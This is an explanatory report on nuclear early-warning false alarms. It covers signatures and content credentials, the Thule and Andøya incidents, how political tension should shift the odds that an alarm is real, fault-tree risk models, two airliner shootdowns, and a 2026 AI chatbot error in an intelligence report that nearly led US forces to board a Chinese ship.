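### Digital signatures and content credentials

Error-detecting codes catch accidental changes, but a forger can alter a message and calculate a new code to match. A digital signature also detects deliberate changes. The sender keeps a secret number, called a private key, and gives out a matching public key. To sign a message, the sender's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint and uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if even one bit of the message has changed.

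What a signature proves depends on which device in the chain signs the data. If each sensor in 1980 had signed its own data, the command posts could have seen that the warning of 2,020 missiles carried no sensor's signature. But if the multiplexer had signed the messages after corrupting them, every signature would have been valid. In 1979, NORAD's computers might have signed the simulated attack data just as they would have signed real data. Engineers could prevent this by giving test software a separate key and having live displays reject any message signed with it.

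An adversary could record a genuine launch report and resend it during a crisis, and its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the signed part of the message has to include the time and a serial number. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign any message.

Content credentials apply the same method to photographs, video and documents. These signed records can show which device made a file and what software edited it. They are based on an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. An officer who found a video of a foreign leader announcing an attack could check whether a known broadcaster had signed it. A missing credential would prove little, because most genuine videos have none and many websites remove credentials from uploaded files.

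Neither method can show that the content is true. The Soviet satellite of 1983 could have sent all five of its false launch reports with valid signatures. In 2025, a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode to obtain valid credentials for an image that the camera had not originally taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. At the end of its online copy of Hart and Goldwater's report, the US Government Publishing Office attests that nobody has altered the document since its release, but not that the report is accurate.

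### The Chinese ship

In 2026, the US military nearly acted on a false claim in an intelligence report from a real analyst. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes how the report circulated across the military that spring, during the war with Iran. The false claim was that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

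Officials then discovered that an AI chatbot used by the analyst had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that they found the error shortly before the planned boarding. A digital signature on the report would not have exposed the error, because it would only have confirmed that the analyst sent it. Officials had to check the evidence behind the description of the cargo. If the report had marked which statements came from a chatbot and what the chatbot had based them on, its readers could have started that check before forces began to prepare.

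The officials still had time to investigate because a ship takes days to cross an ocean, but officers who receive a missile warning may have only ten minutes.

CNN's story relies on four unnamed people. One of them said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's opinion, as a boarding might have caused a diplomatic crisis without leading to war. CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going, and US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. Other outlets soon repeated CNN's account, including Ynet in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), so their stories do not independently confirm it.

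## What does political context add to the sensor data?

A warning can have a harmless cause even if the sensor is working and the message reaches the command post unaltered, because radars and satellites also detect missile tests, research rockets and the moon. To interpret such a warning, officers need information that sensors can't supply, such as whether the two countries are in a crisis, who has announced a launch, and how an enemy would probably begin a war.

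### Prior probability and expected pattern

Officers know some of the political context before any alarm sounds, and it sets their prior probability of an attack. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, an account of the Russian system, explains that a serious international crisis precedes the use of nuclear weapons in virtually every scenario. The National Security Archive likewise considers it very unlikely that the Soviets would have attacked without a prior confrontation, although Washington planned for that case. If this is right, most of the risk falls in a few tense weeks, and the chance of attack on an ordinary day is well below the daily average.

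In the earlier example where 1% of the satellites' false alarms share a cause with a radar false alarm, an alarm from both meant a 5% chance of attack. If officers have good reason to think an attack is ten times less likely than the example assumes, that chance falls to about 0.5%. With two fully independent sensors, the same change in assumption lowers the chance only from 96% to 73%. Good relations with the other country therefore don't justify ignoring two independent detections, but they matter a great deal if the sensors might share a fault.

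Officers also expect a real attack to involve a certain number of missiles, coming from certain places and aimed at certain targets. How well an alarm matches these expectations changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, and that 90 in 100 false alarms show five or fewer. A report of five missiles or fewer is then 90 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. Such a report would reduce the chance of an attack after a satellite alarm from 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 170,000.

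Petrov reasoned this way in 1983, but a false alarm can also look like a real attack. The simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was as large as expected of a real one because its programmers had designed it to resemble a Soviet attack.

### The moon over Thule

The radar station at Thule, Greenland, had been in service for only a few days when it reported a possible missile attack on 5 October 1960. The alarm was at level five, then the highest. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, the radar had detected the rising moon.

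An echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds to return, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. An echo from a missile at the edge of the radar's range, about 4,600 kilometres away, takes 0.03 seconds. Because a radar sends out pulse after pulse, its computer can match a late echo to the wrong pulse and make a very distant object appear much closer than it is.

In the best-known version of the story, the officer in charge at NORAD, a Canadian air marshal named Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was told that Khrushchev was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and decided that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the United States while its leader was there. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells it this way in a passage that Ahuja (2013) quotes in *Man and Machine*.

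The question was in print by November 1961, in an article against fallout shelters that Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, shared with *The Nation*. The writer, a Harvard teaching fellow, called Khrushchev's whereabouts "one reason" the United States had not retaliated during a false alarm, and added that an attack would have seemed more credible if Khrushchev had been working from a bomb shelter.

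The official histories give a different reason. Ray writes that NORAD treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, also mentions the missing impact points and adds that the Strategic Air Command reached the same conclusion as NORAD. Neither account of the alarm mentions Khrushchev.

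Other details vary widely. Fryklund wrote in 1962 that the radar had reported one missile. Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a dramatised television programme, described more than a hundred objects and officers who thought of advising Washington to retaliate. The profile of Holmes describes bombers waiting on runways. MacKenzie writes that level five meant a 99.9% likelihood of attack. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats that figure and notes that some accounts describe a calm check of the system and others a "sense of panic".

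Slemon may well have asked his question, but the missing impact points were probably enough to expose the error. They were also better evidence than Khrushchev's visit, which made a planned attack less likely but did not affect the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Missiles from such a launch would still have had impact points.

The object's speed was another clue. The radar scanned two fan-shaped areas of sky, one above the other, and the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower to the upper, while a missile would have taken a minute or two. But officers who might have only 15 minutes' warning could not wait 20 minutes to rule out an attack. Engineers later kept the moon's echoes from reaching the computer.

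### The rocket from Andøya

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off north-west Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, detected the rocket. On radar, it looked like a Trident, the nuclear missile that American submarines carry.

Scientists often launched rockets from Andøya, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than usual. Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, reproduces its planned flight:

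| Time after launch | Event | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 55 seconds | The third stage burns out | 58 km |
| 65 seconds | The nose cone comes off | 79 km |
| 74 to 93 seconds | The fourth stage burns | 99 to 156 km |
| 11 minutes 38 seconds | The rocket reaches its highest point | 1,383 km |
| 22 minutes 22 seconds | The rocket lands, 1,829 km from Andøya | 0 km |

Forden and colleagues explain why the rocket resembled a Trident missile on radar. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar's horizon, but its momentum carried it into view. It then trailed the fourth stage at about the same speed and distance as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. The fourth stage climbed like a Trident powered by its second stage, and the rocket's nose cone came off at a height and speed similar to a Trident's. The researchers think the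 radar's computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at these signs.

Once the fourth stage had burned out, the rocket was coasting, and a computer could calculate that it would land outside Russia. This would have settled the matter if the only concern had been a warhead hitting a Russian city.

But the rocket's path crossed the route missiles would take from the main American missile fields to Moscow. A Trident on that path could have set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind the radar before the main attack came over the horizon. Such a missile would not need to land in Russia, so the harmless impact point was much weaker evidence of a false alarm than the missing impact points had been at Thule.

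Russia's satellites provided better evidence. According to Chatham House, two of them, Cosmos 2217 and Cosmos 2261, were covering the American missile fields. They would have detected a launch there within minutes. In Forden's view, President Boris Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was on its way.

However, the satellites did not cover the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific from which submarines could fire. If half of all attacks that began by blinding the radar would use only submarine missiles, the lack of a satellite detection could at most halve the odds of such an attack.

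The political situation was also reassuring. In 1994, Yeltsin and President Clinton had agreed to stop targeting missiles at each other's countries. But Chatham House notes that an American submarine had collided with a Russian missile submarine in the Arctic Ocean in 1993, which may have made the crew at Olenegorsk more likely to see a threat.

Norway had supplied the most useful piece of context, but the crew did not have it. On 21 December 1994, the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries, including Russia, that the launch would take place between 15 January and 10 February. The letter gave the launch site's location and the coordinates of the areas where parts of the rocket should fall.

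Accounts differ on where the letter was lost. Some blame the Russian foreign ministry for failing to tell the military, while the US senator Pat Roberts said that the letter "got lost in the mail". The Jamestown Foundation reports that the information was lost somewhere in the Russian bureaucracy and apparently never reached the missile force's command centre.

### How dangerous was the 1995 alarm?

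According to the Nuclear Museum, Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time and had followed the missile's whole flight with his commanders. The case, called the Cheget, links the president to the military leadership and lets him authorise a launch, but it can't fire missiles by itself. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, writes that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also received their cases, and that Russia's strategic forces went on high alert.

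How much of this happened during the flight is uncertain. Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, notes that Russia has never officially disclosed the details. He thinks the alarm probably reached the country's top leaders before officers recognised that the rocket was harmless. But in the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), he suggests that someone may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the following day.

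In 1997, Viktor Litovkin of the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* offered a motive for exaggerating the alarm. He wrote that officers at the radar station had quickly seen that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and posed no danger. His sources told him of a plan at the time of the alarm to put missile defence under the commander of the missile forces. In his account, the alarm gave missile defence officers a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were, and so to delay the reform. Litovkin's account appears in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, a collection of reports on the alarm.

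The most dramatic version comes from EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, whose history page says Russian submarine commanders received orders to prepare for combat. The page cites no source for this. It also says the news came out a week later, but Yeltsin spoke about the alarm the day after it happened.

Experts disagree just as much about how dangerous the alarm was. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) includes an imagined "timeline for a catastrophe" that begins with the alarm. Forden writes that Russia was ready, at least for a few moments, to launch a full-scale attack. Podvig rates the danger "three out of 10" and considers several Cold War incidents far more serious. Vladimir Dvorkin, the retired Russian general, saw no danger at all. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian arms control expert, argued in a Frontline interview that the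 system had proved its efficiency because it checked the launch and informed the president.

Both camps had reasons to favor their own accounts. Blair and his co-authors wanted governments to take missiles off high alert, and Russian officers did not want to look incompetent. The evidence supports a real radar alarm that went far up the chain of command and ended after about ten minutes, when the rocket was near its highest point. There is no good evidence that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch. The satellites that reassured the Russians were in unusually good order in 1995. Forden and colleagues wrote that by 2000 most had failed or were drifting out of control, and that the same rocket would then have left Russian leaders with far less information.

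### How context reaches a warning centre

Norway's letter contained the right information and went out more than a month before the launch, but it was useless because it never reached the people watching the radar. Other kinds of context also have to reach the warning centre to be useful.

Intelligence staff can report whether an enemy is preparing for war, although they are more likely to notice large preparations than small ones. Wainstein and colleagues write that the US Navy's underwater listening system could presumably discourage the Soviet Union from suddenly massing submarines off the American coast, because it would risk early discovery. A few carefully handled submarines could still have approached and fired without warning. A report that nothing unusual is happening should therefore lower the estimated probability of a massive attack more than that of a small one.

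Operators can explain many radar detections by checking the catalogue of objects in orbit. Soon after the moon alarm, satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms at Thule and its sister station in Alaska, until engineers installed a fix in July 1961. According to NORAD's historical summary, the Defense Secretary notified the Air Force and Navy on 10 October 1960, five days after the moon alarm, that he had decided to give NORAD operational control of the network that tracked objects in space. The timing may be a coincidence. With both the warning radars and the tracking network under its control, NORAD could more easily compare a radar alarm with known objects. This comparison is less reliable when an object is about to fall out of orbit, like the rocket body that caused a false alarm at the Mount Hebo radar in 1979, because drag from the upper air makes its path hard to predict.

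Solar forecasters can warn that radio noise is coming from the sun, as they did at NORAD's headquarters in 1967. Their reports help explain jammed or noisy radars, but they don't explain a clear track that leads back to a missile field.

Governments can also announce launches in advance. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to exchange such notices quickly and securely. The following year, they signed an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. It did not cover the Andøya launch, which was scientific. Norway had no risk reduction channel of its own with Russia, so it announced the launch by letter.

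Norway launched a similar rocket in January 1999, again after notifying Russia. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Russian missile forces announced the same day that their sensors had detected it and confirmed that it posed no threat. The notice may explain why the Russians judged it harmless, but they had also seen such a rocket before.

An advance notice is weaker evidence when it comes from the country that might be attacking, since an attacker could lie. Forden raises this objection to a joint warning centre in Moscow that the United States and Russia planned after 1998. He argues that Russians would not believe the United States would share signs of its own attack. American officials admitted to him that in 1995 the centre could have helped only by passing on the launch notice, though that was the step that had failed.

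A notice is more useful if it contains details that the radar crew can check. If the officers at Olenegorsk had had Norway's letter, they could have compared the launch site and predicted impact areas with the track on their screens. A match would have ruled out most attacks, but not a nuclear explosion meant to blind the radar, because a rocket carrying a warhead could follow the announced path until the warhead went off.

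### Would anyone start a war with a few missiles?

Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles assumes that the attacker wants to destroy the other side's forces in the first strike. A handful of missiles couldn't do that, and the surviving forces could retaliate. Russian experts told Forden and colleagues that Russian doctrine requires officers to detect a massive attack before the country fires back. Some Western analysts believe a smaller attack would be enough.

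The argument is much weaker if the first missiles have another purpose, such as blinding the radars, as the Russians feared in 1995. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon, Starfish, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Postol estimates that a radar searching the sky behind such an explosion could not detect anything there for tens of minutes. A land-based missile could cover most of its route in that time.

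A small strike might also aim to kill the leaders who could order retaliation. Wainstein and colleagues considered command centres especially vulnerable to a few submarines that approached unnoticed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guard against the same danger. It was designed to let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if they had lost contact with their leaders and nuclear weapons were exploding.

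In the television programme that Time reviewed, a NORAD officer imagined an even smaller attack, in which the Soviet Union fired one missile at Detroit and then telephoned President Kennedy to apologise for a terrible mistake. The attacker would supply the false context itself, and firing only one missile would make the excuse more believable.

These possibilities change the earlier calculation. There, a report of five missiles cut the chance of attack to about 1 in 170,000, on the assumption that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer. If half would begin that way, the chance falls only to about 1 in 3,400. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and an enemy who knew that officers dismissed small attacks would have a reason to plan one.

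Officers can improve the test by also considering where the missiles are heading. A single missile heading for a capital, or for the sky in front of a warning radar, deserves more concern than five heading for an empty stretch of ocean. In 1995, the path was a cause for concern even though the number of missiles was reassuring.

Leaders can also wait when a small strike would not destroy their ability to respond. Even at 1 in 3,400, a false alarm is far more likely than an attack, and a country with missile submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate after the first explosions. The decision is much harder for a government that depends on missiles in silos. Postol estimates that Russia's radars would give seven to eight minutes' warning of a submarine attack, but that detecting it, conferring and launching the silo missiles would take seven to 13 minutes. His estimate includes one to three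 minutes for officials to confer, when they would have to ask whether the attack made political sense.

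## When does political context make a false alarm more believable?

A crisis makes an alarm more believable, by the same reasoning that makes good relations with the other country a reason to doubt one. Suppose tension makes an attack a thousand times more likely than in the earlier example, raising the chance of one starting in a given ten minutes from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. A satellite alarm still has a likelihood ratio of about 52,000. Multiplying that ratio by the new chance gives odds of about 0.52 to 1, or a 34% chance that the attack is real.

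| What officers know | Chance of attack, original example | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A radar has gone silent for no known reason | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Satellites report an attack | 1 in 1,900 | 34% |
| Satellites report an attack, but a working radar that should detect it shows nothing | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 190 |
| Both report an attack, and 1% of satellite false alarms share a cause with a radar false alarm | 5% | 98% |
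| Both report an attack, and their errors are independent | 96% | Over 99.99% |

The thousandfold increase is a defensible assumption. It amounts to about a 4% chance of attack over a 30-day crisis, and it is close to the largest increase that tension alone can justify. If every nuclear attack would begin in a crisis, and crises take up one day in a thousand, then an attack is a thousand times more likely on a crisis day than on an average day. The Cuban missile crisis lasted between 13 and 30 days, depending on how one counts. If it was the only such crisis in 50 years, crises took up between 1 day in 1,400 and 1 day in 600.

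Officials sometimes reason with such probabilities. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, on the danger of Russian nuclear use rising "from 5 to 15 per cent" if the United States gave Ukraine long-range weapons. He did not mean a missile attack on the United States, but if an officer gave those chances for one over 30 days, a satellite alarm would be 38% likely to be real at 5% and 66% likely at 15%. Two well-informed advisers' estimates could easily differ by that much.

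The calculation also assumes that the sensors work as well in a crisis as at other times. In October 1962, the Air Force put unfinished radars into service and soon had several false warnings. If a crisis made satellite false alarms ten times as frequent, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 34% to 5%.

### Any two out of three

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a researcher on nuclear command, described how NORAD took tension into account. In his 1993 book, *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, he wrote that NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence report of an attack (quoted in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013, *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”*).

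In calm times, intelligence gave no sign of war, so both kinds of sensor had to report an attack. In a crisis, intelligence already counted as one of the two signs needed, so a single sensor could supply the other.

This differs from Marsh's account, in which high confidence always required two types of sensor. The two accounts may be compatible, because Marsh assumed peacetime conditions. Blair's words "in effect" also suggest that he was describing NORAD's practice, and Barrett and colleagues cite no NORAD document containing such a rule.

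If Blair was right, NORAD gave tension too much weight by treating it as equal to a radar alarm. That multiplies the odds of attack by 52,000, which raises the probability after a lone satellite alarm to 96%. Tension can justify multiplying the odds by only 1,000, which gives a probability of 34%. Specific intelligence, such as an intercepted launch order, could deserve much more weight than general tension.

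The rule also let officers skip the radar check when it would have been most informative. In the crisis example, if a radar that should detect the missiles shows nothing, the chance of attack falls from 34% to about 0.5%.

Time pressure makes it tempting to skip this check. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives a timeline for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Warning teams must state their confidence about four minutes after launch, officers brief the president at nine to ten minutes, and the president has to choose a response by about minute 17. Radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, so the first confidence report has to rest on satellite data and on what the officers already believe. Blair writes that in the two most frightening American false alarms, the crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the required three, and lost their jobs for it.

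Blair thought that leaders on the brink of nuclear war would be "predisposed to believe the alarm bells". He campaigned against launch on warning, so he had a reason to stress its dangers. But Marsh's timeline also puts the radar detection several minutes after the satellites' report, so for those minutes radar could not confirm the alarm.

### When a sensor goes silent

Blair also reported that NORAD worried about saboteurs, so in a nuclear crisis it would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive indication of attack. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a broken radar during a crisis could therefore lead to a high-confidence report even though no sensor had detected a missile. It is unknown whether any commander would have issued such a report.

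An unexplained silence is evidence of an attack, but much weaker evidence than a detection. Under the assumptions of the 1961 example, its likelihood ratio is 500, about a hundredth of a satellite alarm's. Even in the crisis, the chance of attack after such a silence is only 1 in 200.

Similarly, according to a book that Barrett and colleagues quote, Russian doctrine allowed leaders in a crisis to consider a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of the warning or command systems. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when drones damaged its Armavir radar in 2024, but it knew the cause and was already at war.

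### Soviet and Russian practice

Soviet commanders expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks this helped their staff dismiss false alarms. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one of about 30 centres obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

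A more alarming error occurred on 13 January 1978, when the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting Communist Party official and ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. An alarm of a missile attack from China reached the General Staff. Officers at the warning system's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land, and nobody began the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

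In a crisis, the officers would have had less reason to doubt either message. Staff at the 30 centres would have expected an order to go on alert.

Russian procedures may also change in a crisis. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a satellite alarm during a surprise attack would connect the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and would help to switch the command system from regular duty to combat mode. If they had already switched it because of a crisis, the satellite signal might matter less. Barrett and colleagues infer that satellites might then no longer serve as the second, confirming sensor. Radars alone can also trigger a "missile attack" signal, though the system may then apply stricter criteria and track the targets for longer. These stricter checks are a sensible precaution, but they don't protect against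 an error that looks convincing for several minutes.

The Soviet practice of waiting for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch was another safeguard, and it did not depend on the level of political tension. Russia may have kept this practice, but Podvig notes that since 2020 its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are approaching. A 2024 revision added mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Russia may intend the wording mainly to make an attacker uncertain.

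Podvig thinks Russia and the United States are more hostile to each other now than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis, but that the danger may also have made all sides more careful. The physicist Theodore Postol, in a news release from the Institute for Public Accuracy, notes that the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 happened at a politically calm time. He thinks there would be a very serious risk of nuclear war if Russia made the same mistake when tensions were high.

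One side can also see a crisis where the other does not. Barrett gives the example of Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. By his account, Soviet leaders briefly thought it was cover for a nuclear strike. Western officers who saw only a routine exercise would not have known how believable an alarm had become in Moscow.

### The 50% estimate

In 1986, Wallace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of a sufficiently severe false alarm during a lengthy crisis, based on NORAD's data and a model of the steps from a warning to a launch. They found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and believed that both superpowers would feel forced to adopt it in a serious crisis.

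Models of this kind compare two times: how long officers need to expose a false alarm, and how long leaders can wait before they must decide. If exposing an alarm takes y minutes on average, and the times follow the exponential distribution that is common in such models, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is

e^(−w/y)

Barrett and colleagues later based many of their inputs on this work. Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. Under launch on warning, their most likely decision time for the United States is about 20 minutes for land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes for submarine-launched missiles. With these values, an alarm would outlast the decision time in 0.3% of cases for land-based missiles and 40% for submarine-launched missiles.

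In 1983, NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats, or about 21 every 30 days. The chance that at least one of those 21 would last longer than the decision time is 6% if all concerned land-based missiles, but it is almost certain if all concerned submarine missiles. The 50% estimate is between these extremes, and a modest shift in the mix of alarms could change it substantially.

Marsh wrote a year before the 1986 article, so her objections concern an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey, two of the article's three authors. She disputed what counts as a false alarm and objected that they treated every unresolved alarm as if it would lead to a launch. People would still have to decide to fire, and the computers that assess warnings are separate from those that control missiles. She also argued that officers who had traced one alarm to a fault would suspect a fault when the next one came.

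Her first objection is sound, so the 50% is at most the chance that leaders will face a dangerous decision, and they might still make the right one. Her second objection is weaker in a crisis, when officers may suspect sabotage as readily as a fault.

Marsh estimates one double false alarm in about 19,500 years, assuming peacetime and independent errors. At that rate, the chance of one during a 30-day crisis is about 1 in 237,000. But if political tension can replace the second sensor, as Blair described, a single false alarm could be enough to bring a mistaken high-confidence report to a president. At Marsh's rate of one single false alarm a year, the chance of one in those 30 days is about 8%, which is high for an event with that possible consequence.

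### The fault-tree model

In 2013, Barrett and colleagues added an estimate of how often crises occur, which Wallace and colleagues had not included. They used a fault tree, a diagram that shows which events must happen together to cause a failure and which can replace one another. In their model, a mistaken launch in calm times requires an alarm that reaches a threat assessment conference, officers who take it to a missile attack conference, and leaders who decide to fire. In a crisis, an unresolved missile display conference can also start the sequence.

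They assumed that the chance of a US-Russian crisis is most likely 2% a year and at most 6%, and that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. For both countries they used the American conference counts from 1977 to 1983. Since the true values are uncertain, they had a computer draw 10,000 random combinations from the ranges they considered plausible. They did this once assuming that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and once assuming that leaders would believe one only in a crisis.

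| Annual chance of a mistaken US or Russian launch | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

Based on the mean values, crises account for about half the total risk. At their assumed frequency and length, they take up only about 0.16% of the time, so a day of crisis is roughly 600 times as dangerous as a calm day. The same figures imply about one mistaken launch for every three crises, not far below the 1986 estimate.

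The weakest inputs are the estimated chances that leaders would fire. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues had one case, the 1995 rocket, in which Yeltsin did not fire. From this case, their formula gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would fire the next time. They had no cases for a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages 50%. Both estimates reflect a lack of data more than knowledge of how leaders behave. Even the 1995 case may not count, because Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase that day.

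The model leaves out the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions, which probably makes its risk estimate too high. It also treats false alarms as unrelated to crises, but the events of 1962 suggest that crises cause some of them, which would make the true risk higher than the estimate.

History provides only a weak check on the result. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without such a war rule out only an annual risk above 8%, with 95% confidence. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single number. The finding that crises are far more dangerous per day than calm periods seems fairly reliable, because it would hold despite large errors in most of the inputs.

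### Two airliners

Nobody has fired a nuclear missile because of a false alarm, but air-defence crews have shot down airliners they mistook for attackers. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and Iran's air force. The crew knew from intelligence reports that Iran had moved F-14 fighters there. They also knew that the year before, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the Stark.

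An operator reported that the aircraft was sending a military identification signal, and others reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain fired two missiles, which destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft had been climbing and had sent only a civilian signal. A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that crew members had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit the attack they expected. It called this "scenario fulfillment".

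A calculation with invented numbers shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that the fighting justified a 1 in 5 chance that the aircraft was hostile, and that an attacker was ten times as likely as an airliner to descend and one-tenth as likely to climb. Correctly reading the altitude as a climb would have cut the chance to about 2%, while misreading it as a descent would have raised it to 71%. The misreading would have counted the crew's expectation twice, once as a reasonable prior and again in a reading that the captain took for new evidence.

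On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air-defence crews were expecting a counterattack. Iran's investigators reported that the unit had moved its launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees and the airliner, which was climbing away from the airport, seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission. A Canadian forensic team criticised Iran for giving too little evidence for its account, but concluded that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target.

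The crew in 1988 misread accurate instruments, while the unit in 2020 saw a wrong direction on its display and found it believable because it expected an attack. Both units could fire on their own authority within minutes, whereas a nuclear launch needs the agreement or obedience of many more people. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how people read ambiguous data under threat than of how likely a nuclear launch would be.

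### Israel in 1973

Officers who are sure that war is unlikely can make the opposite mistake. In early October 1973, Israel could see Egyptian and Syrian forces massing on its borders, but its military intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, still thought war improbable. He assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the concept".

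Egypt was holding a large exercise, which seemed to explain its troop movements. A junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the warning on. Then the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Israel's leaders began full mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, after an Egyptian source warned that war would start that day. The attack came that afternoon, before most of the reserves reached the front.

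An earlier alarm had made things worse. That spring, Israel had prepared for an attack that Zeira considered unlikely, and his reputation grew when none came.

Zeira's low initial estimate of the chance of war was defensible, but he should have raised it in light of the new evidence. Suppose he began with a 1 in 100 chance of war that week. Massed troops are also common in an exercise, so they might only double the odds. Evacuating families makes little sense in an exercise. If an evacuation was 50 times as likely before a war as without one, the two signs together raise the chance of war to about 50%. The Agranat Commission, an official inquiry, blamed the intelligence chiefs for holding on to their assumption despite the signs.

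### Counting tension once

A defender of NORAD's practice could rightly reply that officers should be more willing to believe an alarm in a crisis, because attacks are more likely then. An officer who judged a satellite alarm in October 1962 exactly as on a quiet day would have been ignoring important evidence, as Zeira did. The 34% in the crisis example is correct if the prior is.

But officers should count political tension only once. If they start from the crisis prior of 1 in 100,000 and also treat strategic intelligence as equal to a second sensor, a single satellite alarm gives odds of 27,000 to 1 in favor of an attack. If the intelligence only reflects the same tension, those odds should be about 1 to 2. Officers can avoid this mistake by asking what the intelligence report adds to what they knew when they set the prior.

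Some seemingly new information may be the other side's reaction to a country's own precautions. In October 1973, during the same Middle East war, American officials put their nuclear forces on higher alert because they feared that the Soviet Union would send troops. Blair, then on duty in a launch bunker in Montana, took out his launch keys and waited for an order to fire. He and his crewmate thought that the Soviets might be going on high alert too, and he later wrote that they were. A Soviet alert might have been a response to the American one, so an American analyst could have been wrong to count it as separate evidence of an attack.

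Even if the prior is justified, an alarm with a 34% chance of being real is still false about two times out of three, and a president who fired on it would probably start a nuclear war by mistake.

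## What happens to independent confirmation when AI merges the sensor data?

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, officers must be able to tell the pieces of evidence apart. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture or verdict, can make that impossible. Warning systems already fuse some data, for example by using satellites and radars together to determine a missile's launch angle. With machine learning, engineers can go much further and reduce satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports to a single score.

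### Raw data, learned features and separate verdicts

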